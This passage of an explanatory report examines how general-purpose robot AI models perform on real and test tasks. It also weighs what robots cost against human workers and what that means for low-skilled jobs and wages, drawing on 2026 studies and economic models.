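4. A smaller part of the model starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into 50 movement commands, enough for one second of motion on most of the robots.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then uses fresh images to calculate the next set.

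Because the model recalculates two or three times a second, the robot can respond when the door sticks or a plate slips. An ordinary industrial program can do this only if a programmer has foreseen the problem.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

A single π0.7 model matched the success of models that Physical Intelligence had specially trained for making espresso, folding laundry or assembling boxes. It also folded more laundry and assembled more boxes per hour than they did. Ai and colleagues report its speed only relative to those models, so the results don't show how it compares with a laundry worker. The robots all had simple two-jaw grippers, so these tasks, at least, did not require an expensive imitation of the human hand.

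Success rates were often above 90 per cent on tasks in the training data, and between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks or tasks that were new to a particular robot. In one test, π0.7 had to fold a shirt with a pair of industrial arms that it had never used for laundry, and which were longer and heavier than those in the training recordings. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten expert operators, who controlled the arms remotely and were also using them to fold shirts for the first time, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms better than the tilted grip in its training data.

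Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a task is really new, because their training data are so large that they may include something similar. Success dropped more steeply for another model, from October 2026. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reports success on 80.8 per cent of simple household tasks from its training, 60 per cent of familiar tasks with several parts, and 30.6 per cent of unfamiliar ones with several parts. These tasks were simulated and probably harder than π0.7's, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

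In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable of this kind. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The site reports that success rates were 30 to 100 per cent higher than those of an earlier system, and that the robots worked 20 to 30 per cent faster. These figures don't show how reliable the robots are, because a 100 per cent increase could mean going from 10 per cent to 20 or from 45 to 90.

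The company also tried the model in two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets from a bin of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. A conventional robot would normally need a feeder or a specially prepared vision system to do this. Apollo 2 succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but 凤凰网 notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the robot worked.

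The difference between a 70 and a 96 per cent success rate matters a great deal for employment. Suppose a robot handles 60 parts an hour and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure. At 70 per cent, the robot fails 18 times an hour and takes up 36 minutes of the person's time, so one person can't look after even two robots. At 96 per cent, one person can look after twelve, and at 99 per cent, fifty. The helper complements the robots, but the number of helpers needed per robot falls quickly as the robots improve.

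Physical Intelligence quotes a company whose robots already pack orders at its customers' sites, with a remote team that steps in when needed. The company says its robots pack faster, succeed more often and tire the team less with newer models.

### Teaching a robot something new

Developers usually adapt a foundation model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the new task. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual cycle. People demonstrate the task, and the developers train the model, test it on the robot, and use its failures to decide which demonstrations to collect next. The company began offering this as an online service in October 2026. One early customer, Almond, took four days to get a robot to smooth the rough edges of small parts. That is far quicker than building a conventional robot's workplace, though Physical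 Intelligence chose the example and Almond makes robots itself.

Most new tasks still need this extra training. *MotorMind* (2026) notes that new settings and new robot bodies commonly require fresh demonstrations. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) cites studies in which moving the camera or changing the starting positions of the robot and objects caused more trouble than changing the lighting or background. A user may therefore no longer need a fixture for every part but may still have to place the camera carefully.

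Developers are trying several ways to reduce the number of demonstrations:

- **Coaching.** Physical Intelligence's robots couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when someone simply asked them to. A person then talked them through it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues used those instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, after which the robot did about as well without the coach. Nobody had to steer the arms.
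- **Simulation.** Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, describes a general-purpose Google model that controlled a four-legged robot with an arm. It built a virtual copy of a pedal bin and used it to practise stepping on the pedal and throwing away a can.
- **Video of people.** Dyna Robotics (2026) trained a model on more than a million hours of first-person video, equal to about 170 years of waking life. People can record such video while doing their ordinary work, without a robot.

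### Why generality matters economically

In the task-based model, a machine takes over a task once it can do the task more cheaply than a person. The model leaves out what firms pay to adapt the machine to each task. If adapting a robot to a new bracket cost $4,000 instead of $120,000, a factory would recover the cost after 10,000 brackets instead of 300,000. A workshop that makes 2,000 of each design would need the cost to fall below $800. Cheaper adaptation would spread automation from long production runs to short ones, and eventually to work that changes every day.

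Some evidence, such as Almond's four days, suggests that this cost is falling, but it has not disappeared. Physical Intelligence writes that construction, surgery and warehouse automation would each take "an entire company" to develop. Employers pay about $500,000 to try out Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). Safety may be another lasting cost. A robot that works among people and calculates its movements as it goes can't stay behind a fence or follow a path that an inspector can check, as a conventional arm can.

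A general-purpose robot could also spread its cost over several tasks. A small hotel might have an hour of laundry, two hours of dishwashing and three hours of cleaning a day. None of these tasks would justify its own machine, but one robot that did all three might pay for itself. Many low-skilled jobs combine tasks like this, which has helped protect them from automation. A single π0.7 model can do many different tasks in tests, but each commercial humanoid deployment that Sellers describes involves only one.

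Developers can also copy a skill from one robot to another. Each new weaver in the American cotton mills had to learn the work, but when developers improve a robot's model, they can send the new version to every robot that runs it. An employer then no longer depends on experienced workers for that skill, which may weaken those workers' bargaining position. Companies could already copy a conventional program, but only between workplaces with nearly identical layouts. The shirt-folding test shows that a learned skill can be transferred to a very different robot, although a success rate of 80 per cent is too low for most paid work.

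Investors are paying more for the technology's potential than for current earnings. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reports that the company was negotiating to raise at least $1 billion at a $20 billion valuation in October 2026.

### Which jobs need the abilities that robots may gain

If robots became general enough, low-paid manual work would be the most exposed. Sartor and colleagues reached this conclusion by listing 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground, and comparing them with the 52 human abilities that an American government database uses to describe jobs. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to each ability, on a scale that they converted to run from 0 to 1. Adding up an ability's 16 ratings gives a score R, and an occupation's exposure is a weighted average of these scores:

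exposure = sum of (R × weight) / sum of weights

An ability's weight reflects how important it is in the occupation and how high a level of it the work requires. Knowing where you are in relation to your surroundings has an R of 11.75, while writing has an R of 0.31. In an imaginary job that used only these two abilities, with weights of 0.6 and 0.1 respectively, exposure would be about 10.1. If the weights were reversed, it would be about 1.9.

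Across 774 occupations, exposure to robots falls as the required education rises, with a rank correlation of −0.71. (A correlation of −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites.) The correlation with wages is weaker, at −0.42, perhaps because some highly exposed workers, such as airline pilots, are well paid. Exposure to generative AI follows the opposite pattern. When Sartor and colleagues ranked 22 groups of occupations by exposure to robots and to language models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.93. Construction was the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to language models.

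The table gives the average exposure of some of these groups, in standard deviations above or below the average occupation.

| Group of occupations | Exposure to robots | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and mining | +1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and moving materials | +1.01 | −0.73 |
| Factory production | +0.98 | −0.80 |
| Cleaning and groundskeeping | +0.69 | −1.12 |
| Preparing and serving food | +0.22 | −0.77 |
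| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | +0.69 |

The service jobs that took in less-educated workers after 1980 therefore differ in exposure. Cleaning scores well above average, while care work scores close to the average.

Lorry drivers, crane operators and drivers of excavators, tractors and pile-drivers are among the twenty most exposed occupations. Earlier machines created many of these jobs, or at least made them more productive, but AI could take over the driving. In Utah, a company called Actor already uses one of Physical Intelligence's models in a wheel loader that fills lorries on a commercial site with nobody in the cab.

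Sartor and colleagues stress that their measure is an upper bound on where robots could affect work, because it leaves out cost, regulation and what robots can do today. They told the language model to assume that a robot already had each capability, while Schaal followed Moravec in assuming that seeing and moving are hard for machines. These assumptions make the two rankings almost opposite, so neither shows how soon a robot could lay bricks. A separate study by Anthropic rates jobs by what robots have already demonstrated.

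Robots may also assist workers in highly exposed jobs rather than replace them. Removing "physical collaboration and assistance", which includes supporting people in physical tasks, changes the ranking more than removing any other capability. A robot that helps a carer lift a patient could keep the carer in work for longer, but the index would count this as exposure, just as it would count a robot that replaced the carer. The index also treats the capabilities as separate, although a robot must see, reach, grip and plan at once to clear a table.

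### Robots at work in late 2026

Robot makers shipped almost 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to figures Sellers cites from the research company IDC. About 70 per cent went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. Roughly 7,500 (around 30 per cent) went into real-world work, up from about 3,000 (16 per cent) in 2025. Companies install many times more conventional industrial robots each year, so humanoids are still a small part of automation.

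In the best-documented uses, robots move or load one kind of object. Agility's robot Digit carries totes (plastic storage boxes), and the company says Digit has been in commercial use for nearly three years. BMW used Figure AI's humanoid robots to load sheet metal for 11 months.

| Robot and place | Task | Reported result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, GXO warehouse in Georgia, US | Moving totes | More than 100,000 moved | Commercial use |
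| Digit, Schaeffler sites | Moving totes | About 25,000 moved, with roughly 98% accuracy | Commercial use |
| Figure 02, BMW plant in South Carolina | Loading sheet-metal parts | More than 90,000 loaded | Ended, robots retired |
| Apollo 2, two Mercedes-Benz plants | Sorting brackets | 96% success | Proof of concept |
| AEON, BMW plant in Leipzig | Not specified | None reported | Test |

These are small amounts of work. The BMW total comes to about 400 parts per working day across all the robots there, and Sellers points out that 100,000 totes is a low volume for a large distribution centre. Agility says it has more than $300 million in committed orders from customers including Amazon and Toyota's Canadian factories, which suggests that some employers are ready to go beyond trials. But Alexander writes that humanoids are "mostly still performing", and that the machines now affecting company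 payrolls are mostly wheeled robots, robot arms and software.

In August 2026 a humanoid in Beijing ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than any person has. The same competition included 21 contests based on paid work, such as plugging in cables and sorting parcels. Human Resources Director's *How close are robots to replacing human workers?* (2026) reports that more than 40 per cent of all the events required robots to finish without a human operator. In the others, an operator may have supplied some of the skill.

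Forecasts for humanoids differ widely. Tesla started producing its Optimus robot on a factory line in late 2026, and Elon Musk said it would take at least a year to reach 20,000 a week. That would be more than a million a year, while IDC expects worldwide shipments to pass 750,000 a year by 2030. Tesla doesn't plan to sell Optimus to other companies until around the end of 2027. In January 2026 the research company Gartner predicted that fewer than 20 companies would be using humanoids in full production in factories or supply chains by 2028. Gartner expected wheeled robots built for specific tasks to do better in busy warehouses for now.

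## When a robot is cheaper than a worker

An employer who can choose between a robot and a person will compare what the same amount of work costs from each. A robot may be slower than a person but keep going all night, so the comparison needs a common unit. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work a person does in an hour. A robot's cost for that much work is

cost = (capital cost + upkeep + energy + supervision) / (hours run × relative speed)

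All costs are annual. Capital cost is the interest on the robot's price plus the value the robot loses as it ages (depreciation). Relative speed is the robot's output per hour divided by a person's, so a robot that packs 30 boxes while a person packs 60 has a relative speed of 0.5.

Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to buy and install, interest and depreciation come to 28 per cent of that each year, and upkeep adds another $10,000 a year. Before energy and supervision, the robot costs $38,000 a year. Suppose also that it works at half human speed. In a workplace with one shift, it runs for about 2,000 hours a year and does 1,000 hours' worth of human work, so each hour's worth costs $38. If it runs for 6,000 hours, it does 3,000 hours' worth, and the cost of each falls to about $12.70.

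A worker who costs the employer $25 an hour, including taxes and benefits, is cheaper than this robot when the work fills a single shift, but about twice as expensive when it runs round the clock. The two cost the same when the robot runs 3,040 hours a year, or about a shift and a half. Warehouses and factories that work day and night therefore have reason to automate before shops, restaurants and building sites, even where the tasks are equally easy for a machine.

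The advantage of running robots at night shrinks if they wear out with use. The 28 per cent could be made up of 8 per cent interest and 20 per cent depreciation, for a robot that lasts five years on one shift, or 10,000 hours. If it lasts 10,000 hours no matter how heavily it is used each year, running it three times as much triples the annual depreciation and upkeep, and the hourly cost falls only from $38 to about $32.70. Working at night saves the most when a robot would otherwise become outdated before it wore out.

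Energy adds little to the cost of a robot. One that works at half human speed and draws one kilowatt uses 30 cents of electricity per human-equivalent hour, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Supervision can add much more. Suppose again that the robot handles 60 parts an hour and each failure takes two minutes of a helper's time. If the helper costs $30 an hour, failures on 4 per cent of parts add $4.80 to each human-equivalent hour, and failures on 30 per cent add $36. Running the robot at night as well does not reduce this hourly supervision cost.

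### What robots can do and what they can do cheaply

By this kind of calculation, robots are now cheaper than people for very little of the work that people still do. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, 2026) divided about 900 American occupations into some 19,000 tasks. It defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. According to InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026), this definition includes automatic car washes and warehouse arms but excludes surgical systems that a doctor fully controls.

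The study rated whether current robots could do each task, and in which of three settings. Some robots need a place designed for them, such as an assembly line. Others can work in a reasonably orderly place that they share with people, such as a warehouse. Very few can work in an unpredictable place, such as a city street.

Physical tasks take up 46 per cent of American working hours, and robots can do 74 per cent of them in at least one of these settings. That comes to 34 per cent of all working hours, mostly in limited settings. A robot counts as able to stack boxes if it can do so in a specially built hall, even if it could not do so in the back room of a shop.

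Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, unlike nursing and general repair, where robots can do little of the work even in tightly controlled surroundings. The exposed workers are more likely than others to be men, and they tend to have less education and lower pay. The Sartor index, which was built on the assumption that robots had each capability, gave a similar result for education and pay, so that pattern doesn't depend on the assumption.

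The study also estimates that robots and language models together could do about 80 per cent of job tasks, measured by working time. The two technologies overlap little because robots can do tasks that language models can't. The remaining tasks are highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack.

Robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks, again measured by working time, which is less than a hundredth of the work they can do. In a workforce of about 160 million, that share is equivalent to the hours of nearly half a million people. According to 中村 (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese article about the study, the estimate includes the costs of purchase, installation, maintenance, power and human supervision for a year in which the robots do as much work as a person.

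Anthropic used its own AI model, Claude, to produce these percentages, rather than timing robots at work. Claude analysed the jobs and estimated working time, robots' abilities and their costs, sometimes inferring an ability from examples of similar work. Its estimates may reflect the optimism of the company announcements it learned from, or they may miss recent price cuts. Any such bias would affect thousands of tasks and would not average out.

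최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, reports the study's projection that a further 20 per cent fall in robot prices would raise the cost-competitive share to just 0.8 per cent of working hours. A fairly ordinary error in the cost estimates could therefore make the true share nearly three times as large as estimated, though it would still be below 1 per cent.

The share is also low because the study measures tasks by the time people spend on them, and people spend little time on tasks that robots took over long ago. Robots can spot-weld car bodies cheaply, so few people still do it. If employers always bought a robot as soon as it became cheaper than a worker, the cost-competitive share would stay near zero however fast automation went. The 0.3 per cent figure therefore measures how much human work employers could profitably hand to robots today, and shows very little about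 how much they have already handed over.

### Packers, dishwashers and welders

Packing is one of the few occupations where robots are already competitive. According to 최, they can do 97 per cent of the work. A packing hall may also run day and night and handle thousands of similar boxes, so one installation gets heavy use.

A robot would cost more per hour of work in a restaurant kitchen than in a packing hall, even though washing dishes looks no harder than packing, because it would be used for fewer hours. If dirty dishes arrive for five hours a day, 300 days a year, the same $100,000 robot runs for 1,500 hours a year and costs about $51 per human-equivalent hour, compared with $12.70 in a packing hall where it runs for 6,000 hours. Since the robot works at half human speed, the restaurant needs two to keep up with the evening rush. The two robots would cost $76,000 a year, while a worker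 paid $20 an hour would cost $30,000 for the same 1,500 hours.

If the robot could also mop floors and peel vegetables, and that work filled another 3,000 hours a year, its cost would fall to about $17 an hour without any change in its price or speed.

A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the finished seams. 최 reports that automating the whole job would cost about five times as much as employing a person. An employer could instead buy a robot for the welding and keep someone for the rest, as many factories do. The robot would do part of each welder's work, so a large workshop with ten welders might need only four.

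### Forty years, or fewer

Robot prices have fallen by about 3 per cent a year. Anthropic projects that if this continues, it will take 40 years for robots to become cheaper than people for 10 per cent of the work. By then a robot would cost about 30 per cent of what it costs now. The projection therefore implies that robots would reach that share once their price fell by about 70 per cent, whenever that happened.

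The date depends heavily on how fast robot prices fall. If they fell by 10 per cent a year, they would reach the same level in under 12 years, and at 20 per cent in under six. 中村 points out that the calculation also holds wages fixed. If wages rose by 1 per cent a year while robot prices fell by 3, robots would become just as cheap relative to wages in about 30 years instead of 40.

A 3 per cent trend is a reasonable starting point for factory arms, which have a long price history. It is a weaker guide to general-purpose robots, which companies have only begun to make in quantity. Manufacturers often find that unit cost falls by a similar percentage each time the total number they have made doubles. If each doubling cut the cost of humanoids by 15 per cent, a 70 per cent fall would take about seven and a half doublings, or some 180 times as many robots as companies have made so far. Because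 companies have made only tens of thousands, they could reach that total within a decade or so if the more ambitious production plans came true.

Paying specialists accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of a conventional industrial robot, so cheaper hardware would make less difference than many forecasts suggest. The table applies that split to the $100,000 robot and leaves out the costs of supervision and energy.

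| Change to the robot | Cost per human-equivalent hour, 2,000 hours a year | Cost per human-equivalent hour, 6,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $38.00 | $12.70 |
| Hardware costs half as much | $33.30 | $11.10 |
| Installation and programming cost half as much | $28.70 | $9.60 |
| Robot works as fast as a person | $19.00 | $6.30 |
| All three | $12.00 | $4.00 |

Better AI models could lower the cost of installation and increase speed, the changes that matter most in the table. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) provides early evidence on programming from an August 2025 experiment in which two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, had to get a robot dog to perform tasks. The team that could use Claude did more, and worked faster, than the team that had only the internet. The experiment suggests that employers may come to need fewer specialists, although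 getting a robot dog to perform tasks is very different from installing a packing line.

Language models are also starting to control robots directly. Researchers used to think the models were too slow for this and too poor at understanding space and cause and effect. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, argues that these limitations are beginning to disappear. If a robot became 5 per cent faster each year while its price fell by 3 per cent, its cost per unit of work would fall by about 7.6 per cent a year. At that rate, the 40 years would become about 15.

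Anthropic also modeled faster progress, and the 40-year figure is best read as what happens if little changes. Business surveys cited by InternetUA suggest that robot use in the United States could nearly double within three years. Robot use would then be growing but still low, which is consistent with the projection.

The wait could also be longer because part of a robot's cost is human labour, which doesn't get cheaper along with the machine. The robot that runs round the clock and needs a helper for 4 per cent of its parts costs about $17.50 per human-equivalent hour, including the helper. If the robot's own costs fell by 70 per cent but it became no more reliable, the helper's cost would stay the same and the total would fall by only about half, to about $8.50.

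Accidents would make robots more expensive to run. If every hundred robots caused one $500,000 injury claim a year, each robot would cost an extra $5,000 a year, or $5 per human-equivalent hour on a single shift. Nobody has enough experience with general-purpose robots in kitchens and hospital corridors to know whether the real figure is higher or lower, and insurers tend to charge more when a risk is uncertain.

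The law is unsettled too. *Embodied AI* (2025) argues that existing policies for industrial robots and self-driving vehicles don't cover all the risks of AI systems that act in the physical world. In the short run, these gaps might let companies deploy robots faster. But a hotel chain that doesn't know who will pay if a robot injures a guest may prefer to wait, and new rules could require testing that small robot makers can't afford.

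Customers may also object to robots. Hale (2026), in *People are warming up to robots at work*, reports growing support for workplace robots but little trust in them for jobs that need empathy. Most people say they would not want a robot to care for them, which could protect care workers' jobs for a while.

For these reasons, 40 years is a poor forecast, but the study is still good evidence of a large gap today between what machines can do and what they can do more cheaply than workers. The case for rapid change depends on robots becoming faster, more reliable and easier to install within the same few years, because lower prices alone would probably not be enough.

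### Exposed jobs since 1977

Anthropic also found that over the past 50 years, jobs more exposed to robots had greater declines in wages and employment than other jobs. Each year, robots became able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously could not do.

The second finding suggests slow progress by the standards of AI. Robots still can't do 26 per cent of physical work, and another year at that pace would add only about half a percentage point to what they can do. If the pace was steady, robots could already do around 30 per cent of physical work in 1977, when hardly any workplace had one. Throughout the period, robots could in principle do far more than employers used them for.

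That makes the first finding harder to interpret. If robots were too expensive for most exposed jobs, they can't have displaced most of the people in them. Robots probably caused some of the losses, because employers automated the tasks for which the machines were cheap, and the local evidence from American car-making towns also suggests this. But exposed jobs were often factory jobs held by men without degrees, and import competition and the decline of trade unions also affected those jobs. Comparing more and less exposed jobs can't separate these causes on its own.

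Still, the 50-year record doesn't support the idea that robots have so far raised demand for the people whose tasks they can do, though it can't show how much of the loss robots caused.

### What happens when the law raises wages

A higher minimum wage raises the cost of workers but not of robots, so it offers a test of whether employers really make the comparison in the formula. Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, tested this on American manufacturers by matching confidential census records for 1992 to 2021 with customs data. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, reports that the records covered roughly 240,000 single-site firms, and that a firm counted as having adopted robots once it began importing them from Japan, Germany or Switzerland.

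Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage made firms about 8 per cent more likely to adopt robots. States with high minimum wages differ from other states in many ways, so they also compared similar firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. In that comparison the increase was 8.4 per cent, and it hardly changed when they accounted for the firms' size, age and industry, or for state laws that weaken unions.

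The 8 per cent is relative to the average rate of adoption, and few small manufacturers buy robots. If 50 firms in 10,000 would otherwise have adopted them, a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage would increase that number to 54. The study therefore shows that wages influence the decision, but it doesn't show that minimum wages have caused widespread adoption of robots in American factories.

The study's data also have gaps. A firm that buys a Japanese robot from an American dealer would not show up as an importer, and the sample excludes firms with several sites, including the big car makers. The study does not measure what happened to the workers either.

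Research in other countries also links higher minimum wages to robot adoption. Lichtenberg summarises a study of China between 2008 and 2012, in which a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage made firms more likely to adopt robots, especially private firms and highly productive ones. When Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, plants where many people did simple, routine manual work were the most likely to respond by adopting robots. In Turkey, a sudden 33.5 per cent rise in the minimum wage in 2016 led medium-sized and large firms to use more robots. The German result is the most relevant to low-skilled workers because it ties robot adoption to the kind of work they do.

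In earlier American research, the economists Lordan and Neumark also looked for job losses, using census data from 1980 to 2015 on lower-skilled jobs made up largely of rote tasks. Axios' *Study* reports that higher minimum wages led to automation and job losses in these jobs, and that the effect grew as robots improved. Lordan and Neumark's paper drew serious criticism. The evidence linking minimum wages to robot purchases is stronger than the evidence linking those purchases to unemployment.

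A wage rise is more likely to lead an employer to buy a robot when the robot already costs about as much as the worker. If a packer's wage goes from $12 to $14 an hour, a robot that costs $12.70 an hour becomes cheaper than the packer. The same rise makes no difference to a restaurant whose robot would cost $51 an hour. For now, robots still cost far more than most cooks, cleaners and dishwashers. As robots get cheaper, their cost will approach the wage in more low-paid jobs, and minimum wages could then affect automation more than any of these studies found.

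### Why cheap labour delays robots

Economists long assumed that the lowest-paid jobs were not worth automating, even when a machine could easily do the work, because replacing a low-paid worker saves so little. The workers whose tasks robots can do are disproportionately low-paid, so their low pay has helped keep them in work. It protects them only as long as they cost less than the machine.

Workers in poorer countries are much better protected from being replaced by robots. Suppose a factory worker costs $2 an hour. Even a robot that runs 6,000 hours a year costs $12.70 an hour, more than six times as much. If its price fell 3 per cent a year, it would take about 60 years for its hourly cost to match the worker's. Borrowing also usually costs more in these countries, and at 15 per cent interest instead of 8, the robot would cost $15 an hour. Power cuts, slow delivery of spare parts and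 a shortage of repair technicians reduce the hours it runs. Cheap local engineers would offset some of this by lowering installation costs.

Low wages protect workers only from robots in their own workplaces. A shirt factory that pays $2 an hour can still lose its orders if robots elsewhere become able to sew shirts for less than the factory spends on labour and shipping.

China buys more new robots than any other country, even though its wages are lower than those in the United States or Germany. Mulgan (2026), in *Robots are questions as well as answers*, connects this rapid adoption with the sharp fall in population China faces in a generation. China also has enormous factories that can keep robots in use and domestic manufacturers that sell them cheaply. A low-wage country without these advantages may take much longer to adopt robots.

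## What happens to wages if robots can do most manual work

Low pay protects workers only while they cost less than the machine, so the machine's cost sets a wage ceiling, which is the most an employer would pay a person for work the machine can also do. If employers can get as many packing robots as they want at $12.70 for the work a person does in an hour, packers' pay can't stay at $14.

### The wage ceiling

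An employer in the task-based model hires a person only if w/a, the hourly wage divided by hourly output, is no higher than r/b, the same ratio for a robot. The ceiling is therefore

w = r × a/b

Here a/b is the number of robot hours that replace one hour of a person's work.

Most people can do several tasks, and robots are better at some than others. Suppose a robot costs $9 an hour, packs as fast as a person, washes dishes half as fast and makes beds a third as fast. An employer would then pay a person at most $9 an hour for packing, $18 for washing dishes and $27 for making beds. Someone who can do all three could earn up to $27, because their maximum wage depends on the task that robots do worst compared with people. If the robot's cost drops to $3 an hour, that maximum drops to $9.

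Pay can be lower than the $27 ceiling. If there are few beds to make and many people want the work, people will do all of it and bid the wage below $27. Pay equals the ceiling where people and robots do the same task side by side.

Cheaper robots have the opposite effect on pay when people keep a task that robots can't do. Suppose a town has 100 cleaners with no other work open to them. Each cleaner takes an hour to do a hotel room, spending half of it scrubbing and half making the beds. Together they clean 100 rooms an hour, and hotels pay $25 a room.

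Robots then take over the scrubbing at $5 per human-equivalent hour, or $2.50 a room. The cleaners now only make beds, so they can finish 200 rooms an hour between them. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, hotels will pay about $17.70 a room for that many. This leaves about $15.20 a room for the cleaners, who each do two rooms an hour and so earn about $30.40 an hour. If the elasticity is only 1, the price drops to $12.50 a room and each cleaner earns $20 an hour.

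| Robot's cost per human-equivalent hour | Cleaner's pay if robots only scrub, elasticity 1 | Cleaner's pay if robots only scrub, elasticity 2 | Cleaner's pay if robots also make beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | $25.40 | $10 |
| $5 | $20 | $30.40 | $5 |
| $1 | $24 | $34.40 | $1 |

When robots can scrub but not make beds, a fall in their cost leaves more of the price of each room for the cleaner. Keeping one task still does not guarantee a gain, because pay stays below the original $25 when the elasticity is 1. Once robots can also make beds, they can do all of the cleaner's work, so every further fall in their cost lowers the cleaner's pay. Most cleaners would stop working well before pay fell to $1 an hour, because hardly anyone would work for that little.

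These figures are in dollars, and cheap robots also lower prices. If the robot's cost and the price of everything the cleaners buy both fell by 80 per cent, cleaners paid at the ceiling could buy as much as before. The ceiling on real wages therefore depends on the robot's cost relative to the cost of living, which a model of a single occupation can't determine.

### Robots that replace only low-skilled workers

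Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, model the whole economy and treat robots as a separate kind of capital that adds to the supply of labour. Their "robots" also include computers and AI. In the version closest to the argument about manual work, robots replace only low-skilled workers:

Q = F[H(K, S), V(L, bZ)]

- Q is the economy's output.
- K is traditional capital, such as buildings and conventional machinery.
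- S and L are the numbers of skilled and low-skilled workers.
- Z is the number of robots and b is the productivity of each, so bZ is the total amount of robot work.
- H is what traditional capital and skilled workers contribute together, V is what low-skilled workers and robots contribute together, and F combines H and V into output.

In a restaurant, V would be the cooking, washing up and serving, whether people or robots do it, and H would be the building, the equipment and the managers.

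When robots improve, they affect low-skilled pay in two opposing ways. Robot work becomes more plentiful relative to human work, which makes each person more valuable within V. The strength of this effect is 1/σ2, where σ2 is the elasticity of substitution between robots and low-skilled workers. But V as a whole also becomes more plentiful relative to buildings and managers, so its price falls. The strength of that effect is (θK + θS)/σ1, where θK and θS are the shares of total costs that go to traditional capital and skilled workers, and σ1 is the elasticity of substitution between H and V. Before firms have had time to build more traditional capital, the result is

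change in low-skilled wage = [1/σ2 − (θK + θS)/σ1] × robots' share of the cost of V × change in robot work

The wage falls if the second term in the square brackets is larger than the first, which gives the condition

σ2 > σ1/(θK + θS)

Berg and colleagues set θK at 0.35 and θS at 0.30. If σ1 is 0.5, low-skilled pay falls at first whenever σ2 is above 0.77, and if σ1 is 1, whenever σ2 is above 1.54. With σ1 at 0.5 and σ2 at 2.5, the term in brackets is 0.4 − 1.3, or −0.9. Robots initially make up about 11 per cent of the cost of V, so 10 per cent more robot work lowers low-skilled pay by about 1 per cent. This effect is small, but the amount of robot work in their simulations grows several-fold.

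Wages may recover if firms respond to higher profits by putting up more buildings and buying more conventional machinery, which need workers. This happens in a version of the model with only one kind of worker. When σ2 is 2.5 and robots become three times as productive, real wages stay below their starting level for 20 years but eventually end up 24 per cent above it. Output rises by 71 per cent, so labour's share of income falls from 61 to 44 per cent. In another version, robots can do only some tasks and displaced workers move freely into the others. Wages then fall by up to 5 per cent and take 27 years to recover when σ2 is 2.5, and fall by up to 21 per cent and take 38 years when it is 5.

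If robots replace only low-skilled workers, those workers' pay probably never recovers. Firms can add robots and buildings, but the number of skilled workers is fixed in the model, so skilled workers become scarce and receive the gains. Low-skilled pay falls permanently if the elasticity σ2 is above a threshold of about 1 to 2.1, depending on the other elasticities. In simulations where robots become four times as productive, low-skilled pay falls by 26 to 56 per cent, while skilled pay rises by 56 to 157 per cent and output by 30 to 105 per cent. A cleaner on $15 an hour would end up earning between $6.60 and $11.10 an hour at today's prices. Low-skilled workers' share of national income drops from 31 per cent to between 8 and 18 per cent.

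Adding an industry that robots can't enter hardly helps low-skilled workers. Displaced workers crowd into it and hold down its prices, and for decades low-skilled wages are even lower than they would be without that industry.

The size of the fall depends heavily on σ2, and Berg and colleagues knew of no direct estimates when they wrote. Their rough calculation from American data on computers gave 2.1, and another study, with a different set-up, gave 3.3. Both are at or above the long-run threshold, but they are for computers and routine workers, not robots and cleaners. If a robot could do everything a low-skilled worker does, unaided, σ2 would be infinite and low-skilled pay would equal the wage ceiling. On the other hand, nobody in the model can train for skilled work, and the fourfold rise in productivity is an assumption rather than a forecast.

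### Why the average wage can still rise

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, reach a much more hopeful result without specifying what the new technology does. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods, of which owners of capital get $40 and workers $60. A new technology then lets the same people and machines produce $105. If the return on capital has not changed, competition between owners keeps their income at $40, and workers get $65. Firms may then buy more machines, but each new machine earns only what it adds to output, so its owner's income doesn't come out of wages.

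This relies on much the same assumptions as the rise in average wages in the task-based model: constant returns to scale, competitive markets, and savers who supply any amount of capital at an unchanged interest rate. With many kinds of goods, it also requires that investment goods, such as machines and buildings, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Otherwise the owners' $40 could grow at the workers' expense. Caselli and Manning report that, in most data, investment goods are getting relatively cheaper.

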